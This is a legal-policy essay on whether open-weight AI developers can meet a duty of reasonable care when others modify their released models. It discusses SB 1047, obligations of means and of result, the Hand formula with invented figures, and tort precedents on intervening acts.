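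But Brooks was right about the range of modifications. Ten million dollars is about four million times the $2.50 that Brookings gives as the cost of removing a model's safeguards. A developer can easily reproduce the $2.50 attack before release, but it would be harder to reproduce everything a well-funded group might do with several million dollars, and the developer would have to decide how much of that range to test.

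The August amendment also made the range likely to grow, because a modifier now became a developer only by exceeding both the computing limit and $10 million in spending. Mowshowitz expected that by 2027 reaching the computing limit of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. A modifier could then exceed that limit without taking on any duties, and as computing became cheaper, $10 million would buy more fine-tuning. The amendment that protected small modifiers could therefore have left the original developer responsible for larger changes to its model. Mowshowitz thought this would matter little in practice, because a court would not find that the original developer had materially enabled the result after somebody else had done so much work.

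The threshold also did not address the AI Alliance's concern about small companies that rely on large companies' models. Such a company would have no duties under the bill, but it could still lose access to a model if the original developer decided that publishing the weights was too expensive or risky. Mowshowitz accepted that this might happen and considered it the right result if the developer could not have released the model with reasonable care.

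### The objections that remained after August

The August amendments ended the shutdown problem and relaxed the testing standard, but they did much less to address the fact that developers could not stop others from modifying their models. The duty of care over safeguards and the ban on release still covered copies outside the developer's control.

Opponents therefore adapted the objection to the new wording. The R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, acknowledged that supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith. Its signatories still objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They quoted eight members of Congress from California, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products".

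The final text did not require complete control. The coalition described developers as having to provide reasonable care "that their models won't create harm", which turns a standard for conduct back into a promise about results. Brooks objected that developers would not learn what the same standard meant until a jury decided. Neither complaint depended on the shutdown rule, so the amendment to that rule could not have resolved either one.

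### How the industry restated its case in 2026

In July 2026, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. The first published version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup programme Y Combinator, both of which had opposed SB 1047, also signed. Microsoft's later copy lists more signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives a total of 235 by 2 August.

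The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices for every task. They expect competition between developers to lower costs, and want customers to be able to keep control of their data and switch suppliers.

The signatories of the 2026 letter also accept much of what advocates had said about derivatives in 2024. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But Brooks and Howard had used these facts to argue that developers could not meet legal duties. The signatories list them among the "real and distinct risks" of open weights and argue that the benefits justify accepting those risks.

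Their main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so people who protect computer systems need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. They also say that outside researchers can examine open models and develop safeguards for them. Closed models, they argue, also fail or suffer breaches, and relying on a few of them would leave critical technology in the hands of a few companies.

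The signatories were responding to a threat other than SB 1047. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. The signatories insist that prohibition is the wrong response to the risks, and ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and pay for shared resources such as evaluation tools. They favour rigorous testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but do not say what a developer should have to do before publishing a model. Someone could accept all their arguments against a ban and still think that developers owe reasonable care.

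Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement published by Anthropic that he also opposed a ban, and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he thought a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years.

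Amodei also pointed out that developers cannot withdraw released weights and have difficulty monitoring their use. He proposed mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so rules that burden open ones could help its business, although Amodei denied that this was his goal. His proposal resembles the part of SB 1047 that required developers to assess a covered model before making it available, when they could still decide to withhold the weights.

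## Can a duty of care be met without control over the outcome?

Supporters of SB 1047 answered the complaint about derivatives by saying that a duty of care concerns how developers behave. A surgeon owes care to every patient, even though some die despite it, and a developer could owe care for a model even if it cannot track the copies. This is what reasonable care ordinarily means, but it does not show that a developer can take reasonable care and still publish the weights, because the risk that remains after every available precaution may be small or very large.

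### Obligations of means and of result

Lawyers in France and other countries with civil codes describe this contrast as one between obligations of result and obligations of means, a distinction the French scholar Demogue proposed early in the twentieth century. According to *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, somebody who owes an obligation of result guarantees a specific result, while somebody who owes an obligation of means must take care in carrying out the contract.

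A professional can owe the same patient both a duty of means, which requires reasonable care, and a duty of result, which requires a particular outcome. A University of Texas School of Law note on French case law cites a 1988 ruling that a dental surgeon owes only a duty of means when treating a patient, but a duty of result when supplying a prosthesis. A patient therefore has to show that the dentist was careless if a gum becomes infected, but usually not if a denture doesn't fit. This is probably because a dentist has far more control over the shape of a denture than over the way a gum heals.

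By that reasoning, a developer who has given up control of its model's copies is better suited to an obligation of means than to an obligation of result. The lack of control that open-source advocates complained about is therefore a reason to prefer a duty of care to a stricter duty.

*Des obligations de diligence, de résultat et de garantie* (Crépeau, 1990) adds a third level, the obligation of guarantee. In Quebec law, a person who owes a result can usually escape liability by proving that an unforeseeable and irresistible event prevented it, but a person who owes a guarantee is liable even then. Brooks complained that developers would have to guarantee that their models could not cause $500 million of losses. That would be close to an obligation of guarantee, two levels above the duty in the bill's final text.

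Deschamps, writing about physicians' liability, argues that an obligation of means is no less intense than an obligation of result, though its application remains ambiguous. A physician who skips an essential test has breached an obligation of means even if the patient recovers.

These categories mainly concern contracts, in which the parties can decide what to promise each other. An open-weight developer usually has no contract with the people a misused copy might injure, so the comparison helps classify the duty but does not settle how much care it requires.

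### Trying and succeeding

The legal philosopher Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, similarly distinguishes obligations to try from obligations to succeed. Under strict liability, he argues, people have a plain obligation not to injure others, and their precautions are irrelevant. A drunk driver who happens to meet nobody on the way home has fulfilled this obligation, while someone who spends a day wrapping another person in cotton wool for protection has broken it if the cotton wool sets off a previously unknown allergy.

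The duty of care in negligence is an obligation to try to avoid causing harm. An injured person can sue only if the defendant was careless and the carelessness caused the injury, so a defendant who takes enough care is never liable in negligence, and a careless one escapes liability if they happen to hurt nobody. This strongly supports the bill's defenders, because a developer can in principle do everything the duty requires before it publishes the weights, and nothing strangers do afterwards can make its conduct careless.

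Gardner also separates the capacity to do something from the capacity to guarantee that one will do it. A good goalkeeper can save a penalty but cannot guarantee saving the next one. Similarly, many developers have released weights that, as far as anyone knows, never contributed to a disaster, though none could have guaranteed this beforehand. When advocates said that nobody can vouch for derivatives, they showed that developers cannot guarantee the outcome. That alone does not make even an obligation to succeed impossible to meet, although every release would risk breaching it.

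More care does not always make harm less likely. A tightrope walker benefits from taking a great deal of care, but a whole afternoon of extra practice may tire her so much that she falls. Gardner concludes that there is always a point beyond which further precautions are useless or make matters worse, and that reasonable care never goes past that point.

Testing an AI model for dangers can itself cause harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. Because the company has not contained the test properly, the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. A developer of open weights may therefore need to set limits within a thorough testing programme, such as a ban on building working versions of the worst attacks.

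However, Gardner does not think negligence is only about conduct. He sets out two views of what is wrong with injuring someone carelessly. On one view, the wrong is the carelessness, and the law requires an injury for practical reasons, such as deciding who may sue. On the other, which he credits to the legal scholar Tony Honoré, the basic wrong is injuring someone, and carelessness is an extra condition that makes it fair to demand compensation.

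A careful developer avoids liability on either view. But on Honoré's view, the injury is central to a negligence claim, so outcomes still matter. The supporters' reply is easiest to defend if it is limited to what a developer must do to avoid liability.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American tort law in its Restatements. Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, on physical and emotional harm, names three main factors for deciding whether somebody failed to take reasonable care:

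- how likely it was, foreseeably, that the conduct would result in harm
- how severe the harm could foreseeably be
- how burdensome it would have been to take precautions that eliminated or reduced the risk.

Judge Learned Hand put the same considerations into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of the loss.

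In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to publish the weights of a model, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody will use it to cause $500 million of harm. A $100,000 safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 2,500. Another developer has a more dangerous model, for which the chance is 1 in 20. The same safeguard would cut this by the same proportion, to 1 in 50. The expected loss is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size.

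| | Less dangerous model | More dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm without the safeguard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $500,000 | $25 million |
| Chance of harm with the safeguard | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Expected loss averted | $300,000 | $15 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $100,000 | $100,000 |

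Reasonable care requires the safeguard for the less dangerous model, because the safeguard costs $100,000 and prevents an expected loss of $300,000. By this calculation, the developer would not be negligent for leaving it out if it cost $400,000.

Even with the safeguard, the developer cannot rule out the harm. If 2,500 developers released models like this one with the same safeguard, on average one would face a $500 million disaster. That developer would have behaved exactly like the other 2,499, so the disaster would not be evidence of carelessness.

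The case for the safeguard is much stronger with the more dangerous model, because spending $100,000 reduces the expected loss by $15 million. The developer should install it. But a 1-in-50 chance of a $500 million harm remains, and the calculation so far does not cover whether to publish the weights at all.

Hand's formula can also help answer that question if we treat withholding the weights as another precaution, whose burden is the benefits people would lose. If the developer hosted the model instead, people could still use it, and the chance of harm might fall to 1 in 200, an expected loss of $2.5 million. The expected loss from publishing the weights would then be $7.5 million higher than from hosting. On these figures, publication would be careless unless it brought at least $7.5 million in additional benefits.

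Those benefits include what other people gain. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main advantages of negligence over strict liability, because general-purpose models benefit many people who pay the developer little or nothing. A developer that published weights could cite the hospitals that run the model privately and the researchers who study it, even if the developer earned no money from either.

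Real developers do not have such precise figures, because nobody has a long record of comparable releases from which to calculate a 1-in-1,000 chance. An honest estimate for a new model might range from the less dangerous column to the more dangerous one. California's jury instruction contains no formula either. The example is still useful because it separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release, which people often discuss as one decision. A developer who chooses safeguards carefully can still be careless in releasing the model.

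The figures might also suggest that a duty of care is just a diluted guarantee, under which developers would always do less. Ramakrishnan gives an example that points the other way. A company worth $5 billion has a model with a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent |
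| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent |

Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. Moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost it another $40 million but reduce its expected loss by only $25 million, so if it cared only about money, it would stop at the basic programme. Under negligence, it could hope that a jury would not hold it liable if it adopted the advanced programme. The basic programme would then cost it $60 million, including the expected loss from a 1 percent chance of losing everything, while the advanced programme would cost $50 million if adopting it removed all risk of liability.

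Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would also give the company a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme. His figures support this less well, because the programme costs $200 million, far more than the company could save by escaping liability. Yet Hand's formula requires the programme, because it would avert another $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. For very large harms, reasonable care can therefore require more than a company would do just to protect itself from lawsuits.

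### Developers who try their best and fall short

A developer who makes an honest effort can still be negligent, because courts compare the effort with what a reasonable person would have done. English judges established this objective standard in Vaughan v. Menlove in 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. The haystack caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man.

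Honoré called people who cannot achieve the objective standard "shortcomers". As Gardner recounts, Honoré at first thought that the law imposed a form of strict liability on them. Gardner disagrees, arguing that they still have an obligation to try, but one that requires them to try harder than they can. He sees no reason to assume that people have only those obligations they can fulfil. Both men accept that someone who could not have done better can still be liable under the standard.

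A start-up with four engineers and no biologists could not excuse a missing biological test by saying that nobody on its staff knew how to run one. A reasonable company in its position would have paid outside experts to run the test or kept the weights private until it could get the test done.

A jury could hardly call a developer careless, however, for omitting a precaution that nobody in the field can supply. No developer has a safeguard that reliably survives fine-tuning, so a reasonable person could not have installed one either.

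A developer who argues that no safeguard would survive on a stranger's computer has a good reason for leaving the safeguard out, but that may not excuse releasing the model. Menlove perhaps had no way to stop damp hay from heating up, but he could have stacked it somewhere else. Similarly, the developer's argument gives the jury a reason to ask why the developer put the model on strangers' computers.

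### Can the decision to release be careless?

Every developer can avoid harming people through released weights by never releasing any. In that sense, every developer can take reasonable care, but almost any duty can be met in the same way. Gardner makes this point about strict liability for very hazardous work, where a company that blasts rock can plan to avoid the liability by giving up blasting.

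Advocates of open weights would gain nothing from a duty that developers could satisfy only by not publishing, so the useful question for them is whether a developer who does publish can satisfy it. The developer of the less dangerous model in the invented example very probably can, because an expected loss of $200,000 is small compared with the benefits of a widely useful model. The developer of the more dangerous model may not be able to. The answer for each open-weight release depends on the model and on the alternatives to publishing it.

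All this assumes that a court would treat the decision to release as a matter of care, which the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence law can examine the precautions people take while doing something, but not their decision to do it. If current science can neither predict nor prevent a model's behavior, Weil says, there is no precaution that a court could fault the developer for omitting.

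Ramakrishnan illustrates this limit with the standard example. A truck driver takes a longer route to the shop because it is slightly prettier, which exposes more pedestrians to danger. Few judges would let a jury hold him liable on the ground that the view was not worth the risk. They would ask only whether he drove carefully.

Ramakrishnan nonetheless rejects Weil's conclusion. He argues that releasing a model despite a large residual risk is most naturally described as a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and that courts have condemned dangerous activities themselves. In Bolton v. Stone, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a ball from a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its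 duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

Neither case fits open weights closely. The cricket club won because the judges thought the chance of hitting anybody outside the ground was very small, so Lord Reid's remark did not decide the case. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that no patient should take, whereas an open-weight model may help millions of people and be dangerous in the hands of a few.

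A comment in an older Restatement, which Ramakrishnan also cites, is more helpful because it treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the social utility of the conduct or of the way the defendant carried it out. Publishing weights and hosting a model are different ways of making it available, so a plaintiff could accept that the model was worth building and argue only that the company should have hosted it.

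Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss claims that merely making a product was negligent, so that a jury never hears them. Judges do this because they defer to social norms or to other branches of government, or doubt their own competence to decide. He expects courts to protect AI developers less than drivers, since people accept the ordinary risks of driving but have not accepted the release of systems whose dangerous behaviour nobody can predict. He also thinks a jury would react badly to a developer who defended a dangerous release by saying it could not have reduced the danger, and might even award punitive damages.

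In his search, he found no AI developer that had defended itself in this way. Each had claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for instance, answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by saying that it had tested its model thoroughly and built in guardrails. This is weak evidence, because the lawsuits are few and recent, and a company that hosts a chatbot can cite many precautions. A developer that publishes weights might have fewer to cite, and would then have more reason to try the argument.

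Ramakrishnan thinks publishing a model with a dangerous ability can sometimes be justified. Publishing a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code needs a stronger justification than publishing one that finds only simple faults, and publishing a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own needs a stronger one still. But he argues that once many such models are in circulation, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers. Releasing the same model with the same safeguards could therefore be careless one year and reasonable two years later.

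### Why SB 1047's ban could stop a careful developer

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer can arguably breach its duty simply by releasing a model. SB 1047 left no doubt for the most serious harms, because it separately forbade developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

Gardner argues that nobody can take care by accident. Some lawyers hold instead that the duty of care is really an obligation to succeed in not behaving too riskily, whatever the person was trying to do. Gardner rejects this as an account of negligence, but it is nearly right as an account of this ban, because whether a developer complied depends on whether the risk was reasonable, however much or little effort it made.

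| Duty | What the developer must do | Does a later disaster prove a breach? | Can a developer who publishes weights comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (not in the bill) | Avoid causing the harm | Yes, if the release caused it | Yes, but only with some luck |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | Take the precautions a reasonable developer would take | No | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Withhold the model if the remaining risk is unreasonable | No, though it may be evidence | Only if the remaining risk is reasonable |

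In the invented example, a court might have decided that the more dangerous model's remaining 1-in-50 chance of a $500 million cyberattack on critical infrastructure was unreasonable. The developer could then have met its duty of care only by not releasing the weights or by making the model less capable.

The supporters' reply therefore described the duty of care accurately but did not fully describe the bill. Their opponents were also wrong to treat the ban as requiring a guarantee, because the developer of the less dangerous model could have published its weights and complied with the ban even though the 1-in-2,500 disaster might still have followed.

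Risks that nobody knew about would have been harder for a court to judge. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. If a developer tested its model as well as anyone could and still missed a serious ability, it would have been unclear whether the risk was unreasonable because the ability existed, or reasonable because no careful person would have suspected it. Under the first reading, a diligent developer could have broken the ban without knowing. The second reading fits better with the *Section-By-Section Summary*, which relied on the judgement of a reasonable person. That reading would have brought the ban close to ordinary negligence.

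### Does responsibility follow control?

The complaint about derivatives rests on a broader principle, that people should answer for what they control. Buytaert (2026) defends a careful version of this principle in *Responsibility follows control*. He founded Drupal, the open-source website software, and supports open weights.

Buytaert argues that publishing weights divides control among several parties. The original developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A site such as Hugging Face controls the security checks on the files it distributes. A company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the product can use and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert wants each party to answer for its own decisions, so several may share responsibility for one incident.

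One of his comparisons is with drunk driving. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly intoxicated customer can be liable if the customer later hurts someone. The bar controls whether to pour another drink, even though it has no control over the car, the road or the customer's decision to drive.

On this version of the principle, a developer cannot escape responsibility by saying that it has no control over derivatives, because it lost that control through its own decision. Buytaert accepts that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

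Control over the decision to publish can identify who must take care, but it is less helpful for deciding how much care a developer must take. Everyone who publishes something has that control, including the makers of word processors and chemistry textbooks, and nobody thinks they should answer for every blackmail note or homemade bomb. To decide how much care is enough, a court still needs to consider the likelihood and severity of the harm and the burden of preventing it.

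If responsibility ended where control ended, developers could also reduce their responsibility by giving up control. Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem with evidence. Victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to prove that the attacker used a particular model if its weights are public than if the developer hosts it and keeps records of use. This gives developers a selfish reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a developer must weigh this advantage against the risk that a jury will find the choice careless. Under strict liability, it faces no such risk, because whether it had a good reason for the choice doesn't matter.

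Honoré also argued against tying responsibility too closely to control by comparing acting to placing a bet. People take credit for successes that depended partly on luck, so they cannot fairly refuse all responsibility when things turn out badly. Developers of open weights take such credit, for example, when they praise products that strangers have built with their models. But Honoré thought that to justify compensation, the law needs something besides a bad outcome, such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk.

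Buytaert would let governments block a release only if they had clear evidence that publishing the model would make mass casualties or comparable harm much easier to cause than with the tools people already have, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, though he believed one eventually would.

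This test is for governments, and a developer could pass it and still be careless. The more dangerous model in the invented example might not make mass casualties any easier, but publishing its weights could still be negligent if hosting the model would bring nearly all the same benefits. Negligence law also covers the ordinary product failures and frauds that Buytaert deliberately leaves out.

His question about whether a restriction would reduce the danger is also relevant to care. If people could already download an equally capable model, withholding the more dangerous model might lower the chance of the harm only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 55. Withholding it would then avert an expected loss of about $900,000 instead of $10 million, and the case for publishing would be much stronger. A developer who published after several competitors could fairly make this argument, but the company that published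 first could not, even if it predicted that somebody else would soon have done the same.

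## When does someone else's modification relieve the original developer?

A developer who releases weights carelessly does not automatically have to compensate the people a modified copy injures, because at least one other person, and often several, acted between the release and the injury. For example, one person might remove the model's refusals, another might post the result online, and a third might use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

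When a crime followed another person's act, judges once often held only the criminal liable. American courts now ask whether the first person owed the victim a duty of care, whether a careful person would have guarded against the later act, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. A developer who owed a duty and failed to guard against a modification can therefore still avoid liability if the harm would have happened anyway.

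### The general duty and its exceptions

Under section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their "conduct creates a risk of physical harm". Ramakrishnan applies this to an example in which a developer publishes a model for free without properly testing whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads a copy, and its responses persuade him to hurt himself. Negligence law would apply unless a court made an exception.

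Judges make exceptions by ruling that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), a worker said he had caught Covid-19 on a building site and infected his wife. The California Supreme Court accepted that such infections were foreseeable, but ruled that employers owe no duty to prevent them in their workers' households. Ramakrishnan cites the case for the principle that judges may refuse to recognise a duty if liability would have intolerable consequences for the community.

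A ruling that open-weight developers owe no duty of care to the victims of modified copies would end a lawsuit before a jury heard how the defendant behaved. It would protect a company that had skipped every test as well as one that had tested for a year. A judge can also rule that no reasonable jury could find a particular defendant careless, which protects the company that tested for a year without excusing the one that skipped testing.

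### Misconduct that a careful person would expect

Under section 19 of the same Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. A caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked after a string of burglaries may be negligent, even though someone else commits the theft.

Comment h to that section, which Ramakrishnan quotes, limits the idea. It concerns conduct that is "ordinary and normal" but gives other people a chance to misbehave. An eye-catching display beside a highway may distract some motorists. Some people who buy cars drive them irresponsibly, and some adults who buy guns use them for crimes. The drafters thought it would be "troublesome" to start sending claims against such businesses to juries, and wanted judges to consider first whether a duty should exist. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers have no duty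 to check that their customers have valid driving licences.

Most people who download a model mean no harm, so an open-weight developer could compare itself with the car dealer, but the comment is about activities that society has traditionally accepted. Publishing a small language model is probably ordinary, while publishing the first model that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself would not be. A court could distinguish the two without deciding whether open release in general is normal.

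A developer that breached a duty may still argue that the modifier's act should end its liability. Section 34, which covers such intervening acts, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In a standard teaching example, a man hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, not because it was heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

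Suppose a developer carelessly skips its biological tests, and somebody then removes the model's refusals and uses it to make a toxin. The modifier's act does not relieve the developer, because this danger is what made skipping the tests careless. If somebody instead trains the model to pose as a lonely widower and cheats people out of their savings, the loss is unrelated to the missing biological tests.

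Section 449 of the older Restatement (Second) applies similar reasoning to deliberate wrongdoing. If conduct is negligent partly because a crime is likely to follow, the crime does not relieve the negligent person of liability. So if releasing open weights was careless because people would predictably strip out the safeguards, the developer cannot use the stripping as a defence. The plaintiff must still prove that the release was careless.

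Some modifications are much easier to predict than others. Every developer knows that people remove models' refusals. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that modifiers can also increase risk without meaning to, for example by making a legitimate improvement that also makes the model more useful for causing harm. A developer can expect such accidents even if it can't say who will cause them. It has less reason to expect somebody to train the model on research that nobody outside one laboratory has seen.

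Even if the developer remains liable, the modifier may be liable too. In California, people whose negligence combines to injure someone are generally each liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for their own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If the modifier is anonymous or has no money, the developer may therefore have to pay most of the compensation.

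### The laboratory that handled anthrax

Robert Stevens died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax that somebody had sent to his workplace. His widow sued the US government and Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. According to the legal database Justia, she alleged that the strain came from the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that anthrax samples had been missing there as early as 1992.

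The government and Battelle argued that they were not liable for a third party's wrongdoing because they had no special relationship with Stevens, according to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a laboratory that handles "ultra-hazardous materials" owes the public reasonable care to prevent others from intercepting and spreading them. Justice Anstead (2008), writing for the Florida court, answered that it does.

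An open-weight developer would probably make the same argument about special relationships, because it usually has no connection with the people a modified copy injures. Under Stevens, this argument can fail, at least in Florida, when the danger is serious enough.

The case most closely resembles a theft of weights from a company that meant to keep them private, and Ramakrishnan cites it for that purpose. In an open release, the developer gives the weights away, which could make its position worse, since a laboratory that must protect its anthrax from thieves can hardly give it away. But this comparison works only for a model that is dangerous in the way anthrax is. Very few people have a good use for anthrax, so the public loses almost nothing when it is locked up. Most people who download a general-purpose model have a harmless use for it, and many of them would lose something if the developer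 withheld the weights.

The ruling also left Stevens's widow with much to prove. Almost three years later, the United States (2011) asked the trial judge to dismiss her case or decide it without a trial. It argued, among other things, that there was no "cause-in-fact", meaning that the conduct for which it could be liable had not caused the death.

### The valve makers and other companies' asbestos

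In O'Neil v. Crane Co., O'Neil's family sued Crane, which made valves, and Warren, which made pumps, after he developed a disease from asbestos. The companies had designed this equipment, which was installed on Navy ships, for use with asbestos packing, gaskets and insulation. It originally included some asbestos parts, but according to Motley Rice, a law firm critical of the ruling, the court noted that other companies' parts had probably replaced the originals years before O'Neil encountered the equipment.

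Justice Corrigan (2012), writing for the California Supreme Court in *O'Neil v. Crane Co*, held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, for harm from another manufacturer's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products. The court saw no public benefit in making companies warn about products "they do not design, make, or sell".

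A similar rule protects the makers of component parts. According to JD Supra (2012), a legal news site, the supplier of a defective part is liable if the defect causes the harm, but the supplier of a sound part is liable only if it plays a substantial role in building that part into the finished product.

Open-weight developers can argue that a model is a component and that the modifier makes the finished product. This argument is persuasive when the modifier added the danger, for example by training the model on secret pathogen research. That research resembles the asbestos that other companies supplied, since Crane's valves would not have given anyone an asbestos disease if the Navy had used asbestos-free packing. The argument is much less persuasive when the model could already plan an attack and the modifier only removed its refusals, because the modifier did not supply the dangerous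 ability.

The exception for participating in a harmful combination probably wouldn't cover a developer who only publishes general fine-tuning instructions, but it might cover one who helped a particular customer remove a safeguard.

| What the modifier does | Main source of the danger | Closer precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Removes refusals from a model that can already plan an attack on a power grid | The original model | Stevens, if a court considers the ability dangerous enough |
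| Trains a model on secret pathogen research | The modifier's data | O'Neil |
| Fine-tunes a model badly, so that it misdiagnoses patients | The modifier's work | O'Neil |
| Adds software that lets a model carry out attacks it could previously only describe | Both | Neither, without evidence of how much each contributed |

The last kind of modification is likely to cause the most argument, because the developer supplied the knowledge and the modifier supplied the software for acting on it. Each can say that its own contribution was harmless alone. The developer's tests before release would be important evidence, because if they included similar software, the developer would have known roughly what the combination could do.

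### Should liability stop at the application?

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that SB 1047 made the mistake of "regulating AI technology instead of AI applications". Ramakrishnan also cites a June 2024 post in which Ng proposed limiting liability to specific implementations that meet particular customers' needs. On this view, a company that builds a debt-advice service on a released model would be liable for careless advice, but the model's developer would not.

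A company that builds a service on a modified model has some advantages over the original developer. It knows who its customers are and can test the service for a single purpose. Ng argues that even leading researchers are unsure what harms a model might cause and disagree about how to protect it. Williams and colleagues agree that original developers are unlikely to predict every modification. But they point out that modifiers may also be unable to identify risks, because they lack access to the original model or information about it. They expect regulators will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification.

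Ng's rule is also difficult to apply to criminals. A gang that uses a modified model to attack a hospital has not built an application for customers, and the hospital may never identify the gang. If only people who build applications can be liable, the hospital has nobody it can usefully sue. The victims of a getaway driver are often in the same position, and few people think they should be able to sue the carmaker. Ng's supporters could reasonably say the same about most misuse of AI, but the comparison fails for the rare model that enables a few people to injure thousands.

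Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for developers legally and morally "indefensible", but he does not say how much liability they should have. He imagines a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable just because its model made the theft possible. Judges may often need to narrow the duty of care or dismiss claims early so that developers can get insurance and keep offering useful abilities.

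In Ramakrishnan's example of careless modification, a developer gives a university the weights of its newest model. The university negligently fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well be liable, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would also hold the developer liable unless it had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

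In an open release, the developer did not choose the university and had no reason to suspect it, but knew that some of the thousands of people downloading the model would be careless and a few malicious. For a mistaken diagnosis, the lack of a specific warning seems more important, because the university knows it is doing medical work, is much better placed to check the results, and can pay the patient damages. For an attack that could kill thousands, the developer's knowledge that somebody would misuse the model matters more, because one malicious person among the downloaders is enough to cause the harm.

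Ramakrishnan gives another example in which a developer considers its model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to an outside tester it hasn't properly checked. A malicious insider at the tester steals the model and uses it to hurt people. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer could be liable in negligence. A complete exemption for open release would then have the odd result that a developer could be liable for giving weights to one organisation without checking it, but not for giving them to everybody.

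### Does openness deserve special treatment?

Some advocates argue that open-source AI deserves gentler rules because its developers give it to the public. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces this argument to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities such as hospitals from negligence claims. He argues that under ordinary tort law, a donor's good intentions and usefulness to society do not remove the reasons for requiring care. He therefore thinks the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes special treatment for open-source generative AI.

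Choi makes a strong argument against exempting developers because of their generosity. A hospital that charges nothing still has to sterilise its instruments. But the public benefits of a release can affect how much care is reasonable, even if they do not excuse the developer from taking any. Choi also seems to leave judges less room than Ramakrishnan does to restrict the duty on the ground that liability would deprive the public of those benefits.

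Under Choi's principle that liability should not depend on openness, a court also should not treat a release as careless just because the weights are public. It should consider what the developer knew and what the public weights made possible.

Gabriel Weil would go further and make developers strictly liable. He accepts that AI benefits people who pay nothing for it, but thinks governments should reward developers for this with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer with a generous general subsidy would still have a reason to block any answer that might expose it to a claim, including answers most users would put to good use.

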